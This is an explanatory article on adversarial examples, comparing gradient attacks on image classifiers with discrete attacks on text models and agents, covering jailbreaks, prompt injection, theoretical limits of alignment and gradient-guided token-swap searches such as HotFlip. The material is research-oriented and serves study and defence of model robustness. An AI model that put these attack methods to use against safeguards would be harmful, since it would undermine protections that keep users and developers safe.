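# Adversarial attacks on images, text and agents: continuous and discrete inputs compared

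## What an attacker can change in images, text and actions

An adversarial example is an input, found by search, that makes a machine-learning model behave wrongly. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories such as "cat" or "stop sign". An attacker changes every pixel too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Researchers have since looked for such inputs to text classifiers, chatbots, game-playing programs and software agents.

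Adversarial search can find rare failures that ordinary testing misses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but a capable adversary might find one quickly. If such an adversary searches hard and finds nothing, that is some evidence that the system is sound, but the evidence is only as good as the search. The search works very differently for images than for text.

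### From pixels to class scores

An ordinary colour image file holds three whole numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. Software rescales them to between 0 and 1 and passes them to a neural network. The network multiplies the numbers by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sums, and repeats this through many layers. It then outputs one score per category, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. The program treats these as probabilities and reports the category with the largest.

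The loss is a single number for how far the output lies from some target. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right category: about 0.1 if that probability is 90%, and 4.6 if it is 1%. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it. For this the attacker wants the gradient, a list with one entry per input value, where each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value alone went up slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, keeps only the signs:

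x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient)

The attack changes every input value by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each.

All this requires white-box access, where the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Some systems return every probability, others return only the top label, and many limit the number of queries. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, also lists grey-box access, where the attacker knows, for example, the architecture but not the weights.

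### From a prompt to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, but this is only its position in a list, so token 5,001 need not resemble token 5,000. The model uses this number to look up the token's embedding, a list of real numbers that represents the token in all further processing. From there the computation is much like the one for images. Layers of weights turn the embeddings into one logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

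An attacker on a chatbot needs a loss too, but nobody can write "harmful answer" as a formula with a gradient. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) instead used the probability that the reply begins with a particular harmful string. Computing this takes one pass through the model, while generating a full reply takes one pass per token. The substitute works because, they found, a model that begins its reply harmfully continues harmfully. Their attacker also never controls the last tokens before the reply, because a chat application wraps each user message in fixed markers. Image attacks have no equivalent restriction.

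Text models also have a gradient, but it goes back only as far as the embeddings. It gives a direction in which to shift an embedding, but the shifted embedding usually doesn't match any token. Only an attacker who runs the model can feed it in directly, which is called an embedding attack. Searches that must produce real tokens, such as greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), use the gradient only to shortlist token swaps, then test a sample of those swaps.

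### Small steps and jumps

A stored image is discrete, as text is, because each value can take only 256 levels. Most attack programs nevertheless treat the values as real numbers and round to whole levels at the end, if at all. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, expected the rounding to weaken an attack slightly. When it did, they changed one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again, and this repair never failed.

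Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, found much heavier losses. Of the 20 open-source attack tools they ran, 14 did worse once the images had whole-number pixels, and for 8 of these the gap in success rate exceeded 50%. Much of the difference between tools probably comes from the size of the changes they make, because rounding erases a shift of less than half a level but not one of a tenth of the brightness range. To avoid the problem, Bu and colleagues wrote an attack that searches over whole levels from the start, without gradients. It succeeded close to 100% of the time on handwritten digits and on photographs. Carlini and Wagner could fool Inception v3, a photograph classifier, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change no eye can detect.

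So discreteness alone protects nothing. What helps the image attacker is that the steps are tiny and that a great many of them add up. Goodfellow and colleagues give the sum for the simplest possible model, one that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds the products. If every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 150,000 values and an ε of 8/255, that is about 4,700 times the average weight. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and give a shift of around 12 times. (How far this carries over to real networks is a separate dispute.)

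An attacker can replace one token with another but cannot make part of the swap. For example, they can replace "terrible" with "horrific" or "window", but cannot move it 3% of the way towards either. Some swaps change the model's output only a little, but the attacker cannot scale down a given swap to reduce its effect. Twenty swaps that each help the attack on their own may not help when made together.

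A short text offers an attacker far fewer possibilities to search than an image does, so the number of possibilities does not explain why text is hard to attack. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If the attacker can change each value by up to 8 levels in either direction, it has 17 permitted levels, including the original (slightly fewer near pure black or white). That allows about 17^150,528 images, or roughly 10^185,000. An attacker who can write 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has 32,000^20 strings to choose from, or roughly 10^90. The text would need about 41,000 tokens to offer as many possibilities as the image.

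The sets of possible image and text changes are both too large to enumerate, so their size hardly matters compared with how much an attacker can learn about nearby inputs from one evaluation of the model. For an image, a single gradient gives 150,528 slopes, one for each pixel value. All are reasonably accurate over a short step, and the attacker can follow them all at once. For a text with 20 replaceable tokens and 31,999 alternatives for each, the attacker has 20 × 31,999 = 639,980 single-token swaps available. The gradient at the original text is a poor guide to their effects because each swap is a jump rather than a short step.

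### Bounded and unbounded attacks

If attackers could submit any picture they liked, fooling a classifier would be no feat. Paste a dog over the cat and "dog" becomes the right answer. An image attack therefore counts only if the true label stays the same, and since no formula can check that, researchers impose a perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that the attacker may make. They measure the change in one of several ways:

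- The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The 8/255 above is a budget of this kind.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of values.
- The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, however much each one differs.

The budget is a stand-in for the real rule, and not everyone thinks it is a good one. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes several rules an attacker might face. The strictest allows only undetectable changes to a given picture. Looser rules allow any change that preserves the content, any input that looks genuine, or any input that carries a required payload, such as malware that must still work. The loosest allows any input at all. In one of the paper's examples, a person illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a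 copyright filter. They can crop the picture or re-film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues accept that small budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum test because a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones.

The same rule applies to text classifiers, but the budget is harder to define. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, notes that there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences. Counting changed words can mislead badly. Another survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), gives the example of deleting one "not", which reverses a sentence's sentiment.

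Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, got round this with synonyms. Their program rewrote film reviews to flip a sentiment classifier's label. It could replace at most a fifth of the words, and only with near-synonyms that fitted the context. It succeeded on 97% of reviews, replacing 14.7% of the words on average. In one review, changing "terrible" acting to "horrific", along with a few similar swaps, flipped the label from negative to positive. When 20 volunteers labelled 100 of the altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment, so the meaning mostly survived. The changes were still visible, however. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), the volunteers rated the difference between the original and altered texts at 2.23 on average. Alzantot and colleagues call that a small difference, though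 it is close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contrast jailbreaks with attacks on image classifiers. A classifier should answer "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but not for a picture of a cat, whereas a chatbot should not give instructions for building explosives in response to any input. A jailbreak therefore has no true label to preserve, so there is no reason to limit how much the attacker changes the input. This makes jailbreaks unbounded, unlike image attacks under a budget, which are bounded. Jailbreaks have included role-play, persuasion, gibberish suffixes and very long prompts.

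Some researchers think this makes defense easier, because the defender only has to suppress certain outputs rather than get every label right. Rando and colleagues are unconvinced, partly because a user can break a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. They also note that not every harmful output counts as a successful attack. If a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but reveals no new weakness.

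Prompt injection falls somewhere between these two cases. An honest user asks the model to process outside material, such as an email, in which a third party has hidden instructions. This attacker writes only part of the input and may have to keep the user from noticing, so Carlini, Nasr and colleagues expect stricter limits than for a malicious user, who doesn't need to hide anything from the user.

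The choice of rule affects what a failed search can show. A budget fixes the set of allowed inputs, so the worst case within it is well defined, even if it is usually infeasible to compute. With no budget, even a tester who had tried every 20-token suffix would not know whether a 21-token suffix or a role-play in Welsh would succeed.

### What counts as a success

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. For an image classifier, a program can check each attempt by comparing two labels. For a chatbot, each reply has to be classified as harmful or not by a person, a keyword search or another language model.

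Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) warn in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that judges are often highly imperfect, and that the success rate means different things in different studies and sometimes within one. Some researchers count single attempts, while others make many attempts at each harmful request and score the best. An attack that works on 5% of independent attempts has a 92% success rate if each request gets 50 attempts and one success is enough. A reported 65% for one method against 40% for another therefore does not show that the first is better, unless both numbers estimate the same thing.

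### Observations and actions

A classifier is finished once it returns an output for its input, but an agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, takes an action that changes its surroundings, and then receives a new observation. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, mentions language models that browse the web or run commands in a terminal as examples.

An agent's observations and actions are separate spaces, and either can be continuous or discrete. A program that plays old video games from the screen takes in pixels and outputs one of a handful of joystick positions. A simulated walking robot takes in joint angles and outputs motor forces, both of which are real numbers. A Go program takes in a board of black, white and empty points and outputs a legal move. A web agent takes in tokens, and possibly screenshots, and outputs commands that are also tokens.

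What an attacker can change depends on their access. Someone who can tamper with a camera feed can add a small change to every frame, as in an attack on an image classifier. An opponent in a game has no such access and can influence the victim's observations only by playing. In Go, that means placing whole stones on legal points. In a simulated wrestling match, the opponent can move a limb by any small amount, and the victim's observations are also continuous. But the opponent still cannot set each of the victim's input values independently, because the simulated physics links them. An image-style attack may therefore be impossible even when the observation space is continuous.

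Attackers can still use gradients when an agent's actions are discrete. Many agents compute a probability for each action before choosing one, as a classifier does for labels, and a white-box attacker can use the gradients of those probabilities. But if the action then passes through a game engine or website that isn't differentiable, the attacker has to use trial and error. Rando and colleagues add that when an agent calls several tools in a row, researchers often cannot see the intermediate outputs, which makes an attack harder to refine.

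Some systems accept images and text together. In the open-source chat models that Carlini, Nasr and colleagues describe, a vision encoder converts a picture into a list of numbers, and a trained projection turns that list into the same kind of embeddings that represent tokens. The language model then processes both. An attacker can change the picture in steps of one brightness level, but can change the text only in whole tokens.

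## Theories of image vulnerability and whether they apply to text

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why small changes fool image classifiers, with different implications for text. One is that an attacker can slightly change 150,528 numbers at once, in which case a model that reads 20 tokens may be safer. Another is that any model with a small error rate has errors close to almost every input. If so, text models should have them too, and a search that finds none has probably missed them.

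### Many small changes that add up

The linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues rests on the sum in the previous section, for a model that multiplies each input value by a weight w and adds up the products. When the weights differ in size, the largest shift that a budget of ε allows is

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

because no single term can exceed ε times the absolute value of its weight.

For a colour image with 150,528 values, weights that all have size 0.001 and an ε of 8/255, the score can shift by at most about 4.7, compared with about 0.012 for changes with random signs. The ratio, 388, is the square root of the number of values. If the score is the log-odds that the picture shows a cat, and the initial probability is 90%, random signs would typically leave the probability at 89.8% or higher, while well-chosen signs would lower it to about 7%.

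Goodfellow and colleagues argue that common network designs, though not linear, are close to it because designers want networks that are easy to train. Their evidence is that the fast gradient sign method, which would be the best possible attack on a linear model, also works on deep networks. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, it produced error rates of 99.9% in a simple linear classifier and 89.4% in a deep network. A quarter of the brightness range is a large change, but people can still read the digits because they are nearly pure black and white. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network on digits with random noise of ±ε at every pixel, which barely helped: the network still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked digits. The sum above leads us to expect this, since random noise has almost no component in the direction of the attack.

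*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear account. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into regions and compute a different linear function in each. The paper found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that a line in the attack direction crosses more regions than a line in a random direction. This refutes the literal version of the account, which requires both images to lie in the same region. But a network can still be nearly linear along the attack direction if its function changes only slightly from one region to the next, and the number of regions doesn't measure the size of those changes. The success of a one-step attack suggests that the small effects mostly do add up.

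Little of this carries over to a short prompt. An attacker who replaces 20 tokens has only 20 effects to add up. If these were equal in size, choosing their signs well would beat choosing them at random by a factor of only √20, about 4.5. The attacker can partly compensate by choosing the best of thousands of alternatives at each position, but the gradient is a poor guide to which one is best.

The linear account does apply to embeddings. If a model represents each token by 4,096 real numbers, a 20-token prompt becomes 81,920 numbers, and an attacker who can change them directly is in much the same position as one who changes pixels. So the account gives a reason to expect embedding attacks to succeed, but little reason to expect attacks with real text to do so.

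### Errors close to almost every input

Another group of theories assumes nothing about how networks compute. These theories rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces, any set that isn't too small lies close to almost every point. If the inputs that a classifier gets wrong form such a set, almost every input has an error nearby.

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies this on artificial data. Each data point lies on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to predict which. Suppose there are 500 dimensions and the classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. By an isoperimetric inequality, the errors are furthest from other points when they form a cap, the region around a pole. With this many dimensions, nearly all of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so a cap that covers 1% of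 it begins only about 0.10 above the equator. Half of all points are therefore within about 0.10 of an error, and any other shape would bring the errors closer still. By comparison, two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

The same data also show the limits of the argument, because the geometry makes even a small error rate very harmful but doesn't make errors unavoidable. A classifier that measures a point's distance from the centre and compares it with 1.15 makes no errors and withstands any change smaller than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns a near-perfect robust classifier for these spheres from a modest amount of data. It also notes that the original experimenters found robustness extremely difficult to achieve with standard networks as the number of dimensions grew.

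*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi and colleagues, 2018) extends the argument to classifiers with no ordinary errors by looking at labels instead of errors. If a label covers no more than half of a sphere, the other labels cover at least half, and in high dimensions almost all of the sphere lies close to any half. In 500 dimensions, if a label covers 10% of the sphere, at least 87% of its points lie within 0.1 of a point with another label, whatever the shape of the boundary. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also derives a limit for classifiers with no ordinary errors. This limit depends on how much of one class an attacker can move onto another within the budget, since any label for a shared point is wrong for one of the two classes. For the two spheres, it gives no limit until the budget reaches 0.15, when points from both can meet in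 the middle.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the sphere results a warning about geometry and concludes that they probably don't explain practical adversarial examples by themselves. Real photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. They may lie near a structured surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, and human perception doesn't follow the distances that these theorems use.

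*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford and colleagues, 2019) avoids part of this objection by considering copies of a single image with Gaussian noise added, because the distribution of the noise is known exactly, whatever photographs are like. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ per pixel value and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Then at least half of the copies lie within 2.33σ of an error, though the noise has typically moved each copy by about 388σ. Errors are furthest away when they fill a half-space, which has a flat boundary like that of a linear classifier. This connects the geometric account to the linear one, because for a given error rate in noise, no classifier can do better by this measure than a linear one.

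Image networks can have adversarial examples even without training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves this for several kinds of image network with random weights, again using an isoperimetric inequality. These networks have not been trained on any data, so their vulnerability cannot come from patterns in it. Trained networks might also be vulnerable for other reasons.

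### The same geometry with tokens

Concentration doesn't require continuous inputs. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) prove their results for any concentrated space, including spaces of sequences where distance is the number of positions that differ. One of their bounds gives the average number of changes an attacker needs to reach a bad set of inputs. They apply it to attacks on training data, but it holds for any sequence of independent items.

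The proof is short. Let f(x) be the smallest number of items that an attacker must change to move x into the bad set, and let a be the average of f over random inputs. Changing one item changes f by at most 1. By McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about such functions, the chance that f falls b or more below its average is at most exp(−2b²/n). Every input in the bad set has f = 0, which is a below the average. The probability m of the bad set is therefore at most exp(−2a²/n), and solving for a gives

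a ≤ √((n/2) · ln(1/m))

For a 20-token prompt and a bad set with a probability of 1%, this is about 7 changes, or a third of the prompt. For a 100,000-token prompt, it is about 480 changes, or half a percent of the prompt.

| Length of input | Bad set: 1 in 100 | Bad set: 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 7 changes (34%) | 12 changes (59%) |
| 1,000 tokens | 48 changes (4.8%) | 83 changes (8.3%) |
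| 100,000 tokens | 480 changes (0.48%) | 831 changes (0.83%) |

Long contexts therefore resemble images more than short prompts do. Making failures 10,000 times rarer also does little to protect a long input, since it raises the bound by only 73%. These bounds are upper limits on an average, so a real model may fail after a single change.

Real text violates the theorem's independence assumption because each word depends heavily on the words around it, and documents cluster by language, subject and format. For example, a collection might be half English and half French documents, each 100,000 tokens long, and a model might fail on all the French ones. If the tokens were independent, the average distance from an input to a set of failures covering half the inputs would be at most 186 token changes. But an attacker with an English document would have to replace nearly every token to make it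 French. The bound can therefore greatly underestimate the changes an attacker needs, and the theorem can't determine how far real text concentrates.

Strings of random tokens do satisfy the assumption, and someone writing a jailbreak may use them. But the bound adds little in that case, because if 1% of random strings worked, the attacker would almost certainly find one by trying a few hundred. The bound would matter more to an attacker who has to leave most of a given text unchanged, such as someone hiding instructions in a long document.

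Changing a few tokens can change what a text means, as with the deleted "not" mentioned earlier. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a request for bomb-making instructions arguably becomes harmless if the user appends "Do not answer this". Mahloujifar and colleagues count an error only if the model is wrong about the changed input, so the errors in their theorem are real mistakes. But after 7 changes to a 20-token prompt, the mistake may no longer be about the request the attacker cared about.

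An attacker also has to find the nearby failure. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, give an algorithm that does this for inputs made of independent items. It uses no gradients and only draws random inputs and checks whether they belong to the bad set. Its running time grows polynomially with the length of the input and with 1/m. They also prove that a search needs exponentially many queries if it fixes them all in advance, and that any efficient search must try inputs far from the original. A tester who makes small random edits to a prompt could easily find nothing, even when the theorem guarantees a failure close by.

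Etesami and colleagues extend their result to sequences in which each item depends on the earlier ones, as words do. The attacker watches the sequence as it forms and overrides some of the items, and the number of overrides again grows roughly with the square root of the sequence's length. After each override, the process generates the remaining items afresh, so the final sequence may differ from the original almost everywhere. The extended result therefore models a person steering a conversation better than one editing a finished document.

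### Patterns that people do not use

The geometric theories take a classifier's errors as given and deal with how close they are to ordinary inputs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) look instead at what a classifier learns from its data. They argue that images contain patterns that really do predict the label but that people don't notice, and that small changes can reverse these patterns. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use these patterns as readily as it uses ears or tails.

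"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can destroy or reverse its connection with the label.

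Their main experiment tests whether such features are enough to learn from:

1. Take a training image, for example a dog, and choose a new label, for example "cat".
2. Change the image slightly until an ordinary classifier labels it "cat". To a person it still shows a dog.
3. Put the changed image into a new training set with the label "cat", and do the same for all the others.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on this set, then test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

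The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. If the changes only exploited quirks of the old classifier, a new classifier trained on this set should learn nothing useful about real cats.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels either at random or by a fixed rule, under which every dog is labeled a cat. Random labels have almost no connection with the visible content. Under the fixed rule, the visible content matches the wrong label, so a classifier that learned from it would call real dogs cats. The table gives the accuracy on unmodified test images. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten categories, so guessing would give about 10%. Restricted ImageNet is a reduced version of a large photograph collection.

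| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-rule result is harder to explain away than the random one. In the random version, some visible information about the new label may leak into the changed images, and Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh which found that a classifier can gain a little accuracy from this leakage. Under the fixed rule, the visible content steers the classifier away from the right answer, yet it still scored more than four times the accuracy of random guessing on CIFAR-10.

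They also tried the reverse. They adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until its internal features in a robust classifier matched those of a given training image, then gave it the training image's label. A new classifier trained on these images in the ordinary way had good accuracy both on normal images and under attack. When they repeated the procedure using the features of a non-robust classifier, the new classifier was accurate on normal images but had almost no robustness. Training data can therefore greatly affect robustness even when the training method stays the same.

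These experiments establish that useful non-robust features exist, but not that every adversarial example depends on them. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier could not learn anything useful. The networks with random weights are another exception. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. The theory of non-robust features does naturally explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since two models trained on similar data would learn similar patterns.

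Whether people should count such patterns as mistakes is partly a philosophical question. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) argues that the patterns are useful for prediction on natural data, and that people may miss them only because human eyesight and cognition are limited. On this view, the problem is less what the classifier has learned than the difference between its patterns and ours, but this explanation does not protect the classifier from attack.

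This theory could also apply to text, which may contain patterns that predict the right answer, that readers ignore and that an attacker can reverse with a few tokens. Repeating the relabelling experiment would mean altering texts so that a model gives them a new label while their meaning stays the same for people, then training a second model on the new labels and testing whether it does well on ordinary text. *FlipJev* (2026) examines the related question of whether adversarial suffixes change a language model's decisions because the model follows them as instructions or because particular words push the answer one way. Its results favour the second explanation. This fits the theory, but it leaves open whether those words also help the model answer correctly on ordinary documents, as non-robust features should.

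### Behaviour that a prompt can bring out

An argument about language models can also do without distances between inputs. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider a model that misbehaves with some very small probability, and ask whether a prompt can make that probability large. They write the probability of any text under the model as a mixture:

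P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

Here P₋ is a component that behaves badly, P₊ is one that behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model has seen a prompt. By Bayes' rule, a prompt s changes the odds of the bad component to

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

If the bad component is far more likely than the good one to produce s, the second factor is large and can outweigh a tiny α. The prompt acts as evidence about which component is generating the text, and the model continues accordingly.

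Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence drawn from P₋ adds at least β, on average, to the logarithm of this second factor. Each sentence is also assumed to have a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good), and the bad component's average score never exceeds some negative number γ. They then prove that some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + η, for any positive η, with a length in sentences of

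(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/η) + ln 4)

Because the formula contains the logarithm of 1/α, making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences to the prompt. Based on experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest that ln(1/α) is 18 to 30 and β is 5 to 20. The first range means that the bad component has a weight between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. With η = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of one to seven sentences.

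Common safeguards force the attacker to write a longer prompt but don't remove the vulnerability. If the developer starts every conversation with fixed instructions to behave well, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to them. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more to overcome them. If the developer generates N replies and shows only the best, the attacker needs another ln(N)/β sentences, or at most 1.4 for 1,000 replies. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that choosing the best of several replies comes close to the optimal balance between a high reward and a small departure from the original model. A method that is nearly optimal in this sense can still fail against a slightly longer prompt.

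Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, a model trained to be helpful and harmless. They fine-tuned a copy of it to be disagreeable, then prompted the original with sentences from the copy. The original's output became more like the copy's, and after about three sentences the original had lost much of its good behaviour, roughly as the theory predicts. A standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The copy is only a stand-in for P₋, since nobody knows how to extract a real component from a model. Disagreeable remarks are also a much milder failure than instructions for a weapon.

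The theorem's assumptions are stronger than they look. Anyone can write a model as a mixture, but the theorem needs a bad component that stays bad after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from the good one however long the text becomes. (Wolf and colleagues can let the difference shrink slowly with length, but this requires longer prompts.) A small probability of bad behaviour is not enough. For example, if a model produces a harmful sentence one time in a billion, independently of everything before it, no prompt can raise that probability. The model has no persistently bad component, so the theorem doesn't apply. Real language models depend heavily on context and can imitate many kinds of writer, so a persistently bad component is plausible, but it remains an assumption for each behaviour.

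The theorem also treats the prompt as text that the model might have written. If a chatbot kept users' words strictly separate from its own, an offensive message from a user would not be evidence that the chatbot was offensive. The Llama experiment suggests that this model did not separate them well enough, because the prompts worked even with the usual markers for the end of a user's turn. The score covers only the next sentence, so a model could meet the theorem's definition of failure and still correct itself a sentence later.

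Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training a model with human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer (a smaller α) but easier to single out with a prompt (a larger β). In their experiments, β was five times as large in the trained chat model as in the same model before that training.

A model's good behaviour in tests with ordinary prompts is weak evidence that no short prompt can make it behave badly, at least where the assumptions hold. These assumptions fail for a model with a planted trigger, including one hidden by cryptographic means, if the model misbehaves only after one exact string. Such a model has no component that behaves badly after every prompt, and text that resembles the bad behaviour need not bring the model any closer to it.

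## Using gradients to search for adversarial text

The standard gradient attack on images is projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes many small steps of the fast gradient sign method and, after each one, brings the image back within the perturbation budget:

x′ = clip(x + α · sign(gradient))

Here α is the step size, and the clip function moves any value that is more than ε from the original back to the nearest permitted value. For example, suppose a pixel value starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2. If its slope keeps the same sign, the value reaches 108 after four steps and stays there. The value can also turn back if changes elsewhere in the image reverse its slope. (The attack climbs the loss, so the "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss.)

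PGD became the default image attack after *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used it to attack and train classifiers. As *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) explains, this version starts from a random point within the perturbation budget, so a tester can run it repeatedly from different points. According to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), the 2017 experiments used between 7 and 100 steps, and runs from many random starts ended at similar maxima of the loss. The 2017 paper argued from this that no attack that relies only on gradients would be stronger. If the runs had ended at very different loss values, even the highest would have been an unreliable estimate of the worst case.

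Clipping works on images because any value in the permitted range becomes a valid pixel value after rounding. A shifted embedding usually matches no token, so some text attacks use the gradient only to rank token swaps. Others search through mixtures of tokens and convert the result to text afterward.

### Ranking token swaps

To rank swaps, an attacker writes each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the chosen token is 1 and all the others are 0. Multiplying this list by the table of embeddings picks out the token's own embedding. The loss therefore has a slope for each entry of the list, even though only lists with a single 1 correspond to text. If the attacker replaces token a with token b, the estimated change in the loss is

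(slope for b) − (slope for a) = gradient · (embedding of b − embedding of a)

where the gradient on the right is the one at the current embedding. A single forward and backward pass gives these estimates for every position and every possible replacement, which covers all 639,980 swaps in the earlier 20-token example.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) applied this ranking to a news classifier that reads individual characters. Finding the best change exactly would require running the classifier for every possible character at every position, or about 14,000 times for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70. HotFlip estimates the best change with one forward and one backward pass. To combine several changes, it keeps the ten most promising altered texts, computes a new gradient for each, and extends them by another change.

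When HotFlip could change up to 10% of the characters, it made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of articles. To get a wrong answer with confidence above 50%, it needed to change only 4.18% of the characters on average. In one sentence about a South African township, changing a single letter switched the classifier's answer from "World" with 57% confidence to "Science/Technology" with 95% confidence. The median accuracy of crowd workers who sorted the articles fell only from 87.5% to 85.7% after the changes.

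HotFlip did much worse on whole words than on characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and left common function words alone. Under these rules they fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. This is consistent with the 97% success rate of Alzantot and colleagues, who could replace up to a fifth of the words in a film review, whereas HotFlip made one or two swaps in a short sentence. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that characters are easier to attack because a character-based model computes an embedding for any string, and a single typo can move that embedding close to those of quite different words.

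A small example shows how the ranking can go wrong. A vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, whose embeddings are the numbers 0, 1, 3 and −1. The attacker can change one token, which starts as A, and wants to lower the loss (e − 1.2)², where e is the token's embedding. At A, the loss is 1.44 and the slope is 2 × (0 − 1.2) = −2.4.

| Replacement for A | Estimated change in loss | Estimated loss | Actual loss |
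|---|---|---|---|
| B | −2.4 | −0.96 | 0.04 |
| C | −7.2 | −5.76 | 3.24 |
| D | +2.4 | 3.84 | 4.84 |

The gradient ranks C first, but swapping in C raises the loss from 1.44 to 3.24. The estimates follow a straight line that keeps falling, while the real loss starts rising once the embedding passes 1.2. C ranks first only because its embedding is furthest away in the downhill direction. A search that always made the top-ranked swap would not recover, because the top-ranked swap from C is D, and from D it is C. It would alternate between the two worst tokens and never try B.

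The remedy is to run the model on the top-ranked candidates and compare their actual losses. In the example, the top two are C, with a loss of 3.24, and B, with a loss of 0.04, so the search picks B.

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used gradient search for a harmless purpose, to find out what a language model has already learned. They added a few extra tokens and a blank to a film review, then searched for the tokens that best led the model to fill the blank with a word that matched the review's sentiment. AutoPrompt changes one extra token at a time. It uses the gradient to shortlist k replacements, runs the model on each, and keeps the best. Shortlisting takes about as much compute as one forward and one backward pass, and testing the replacements takes k more forward passes.

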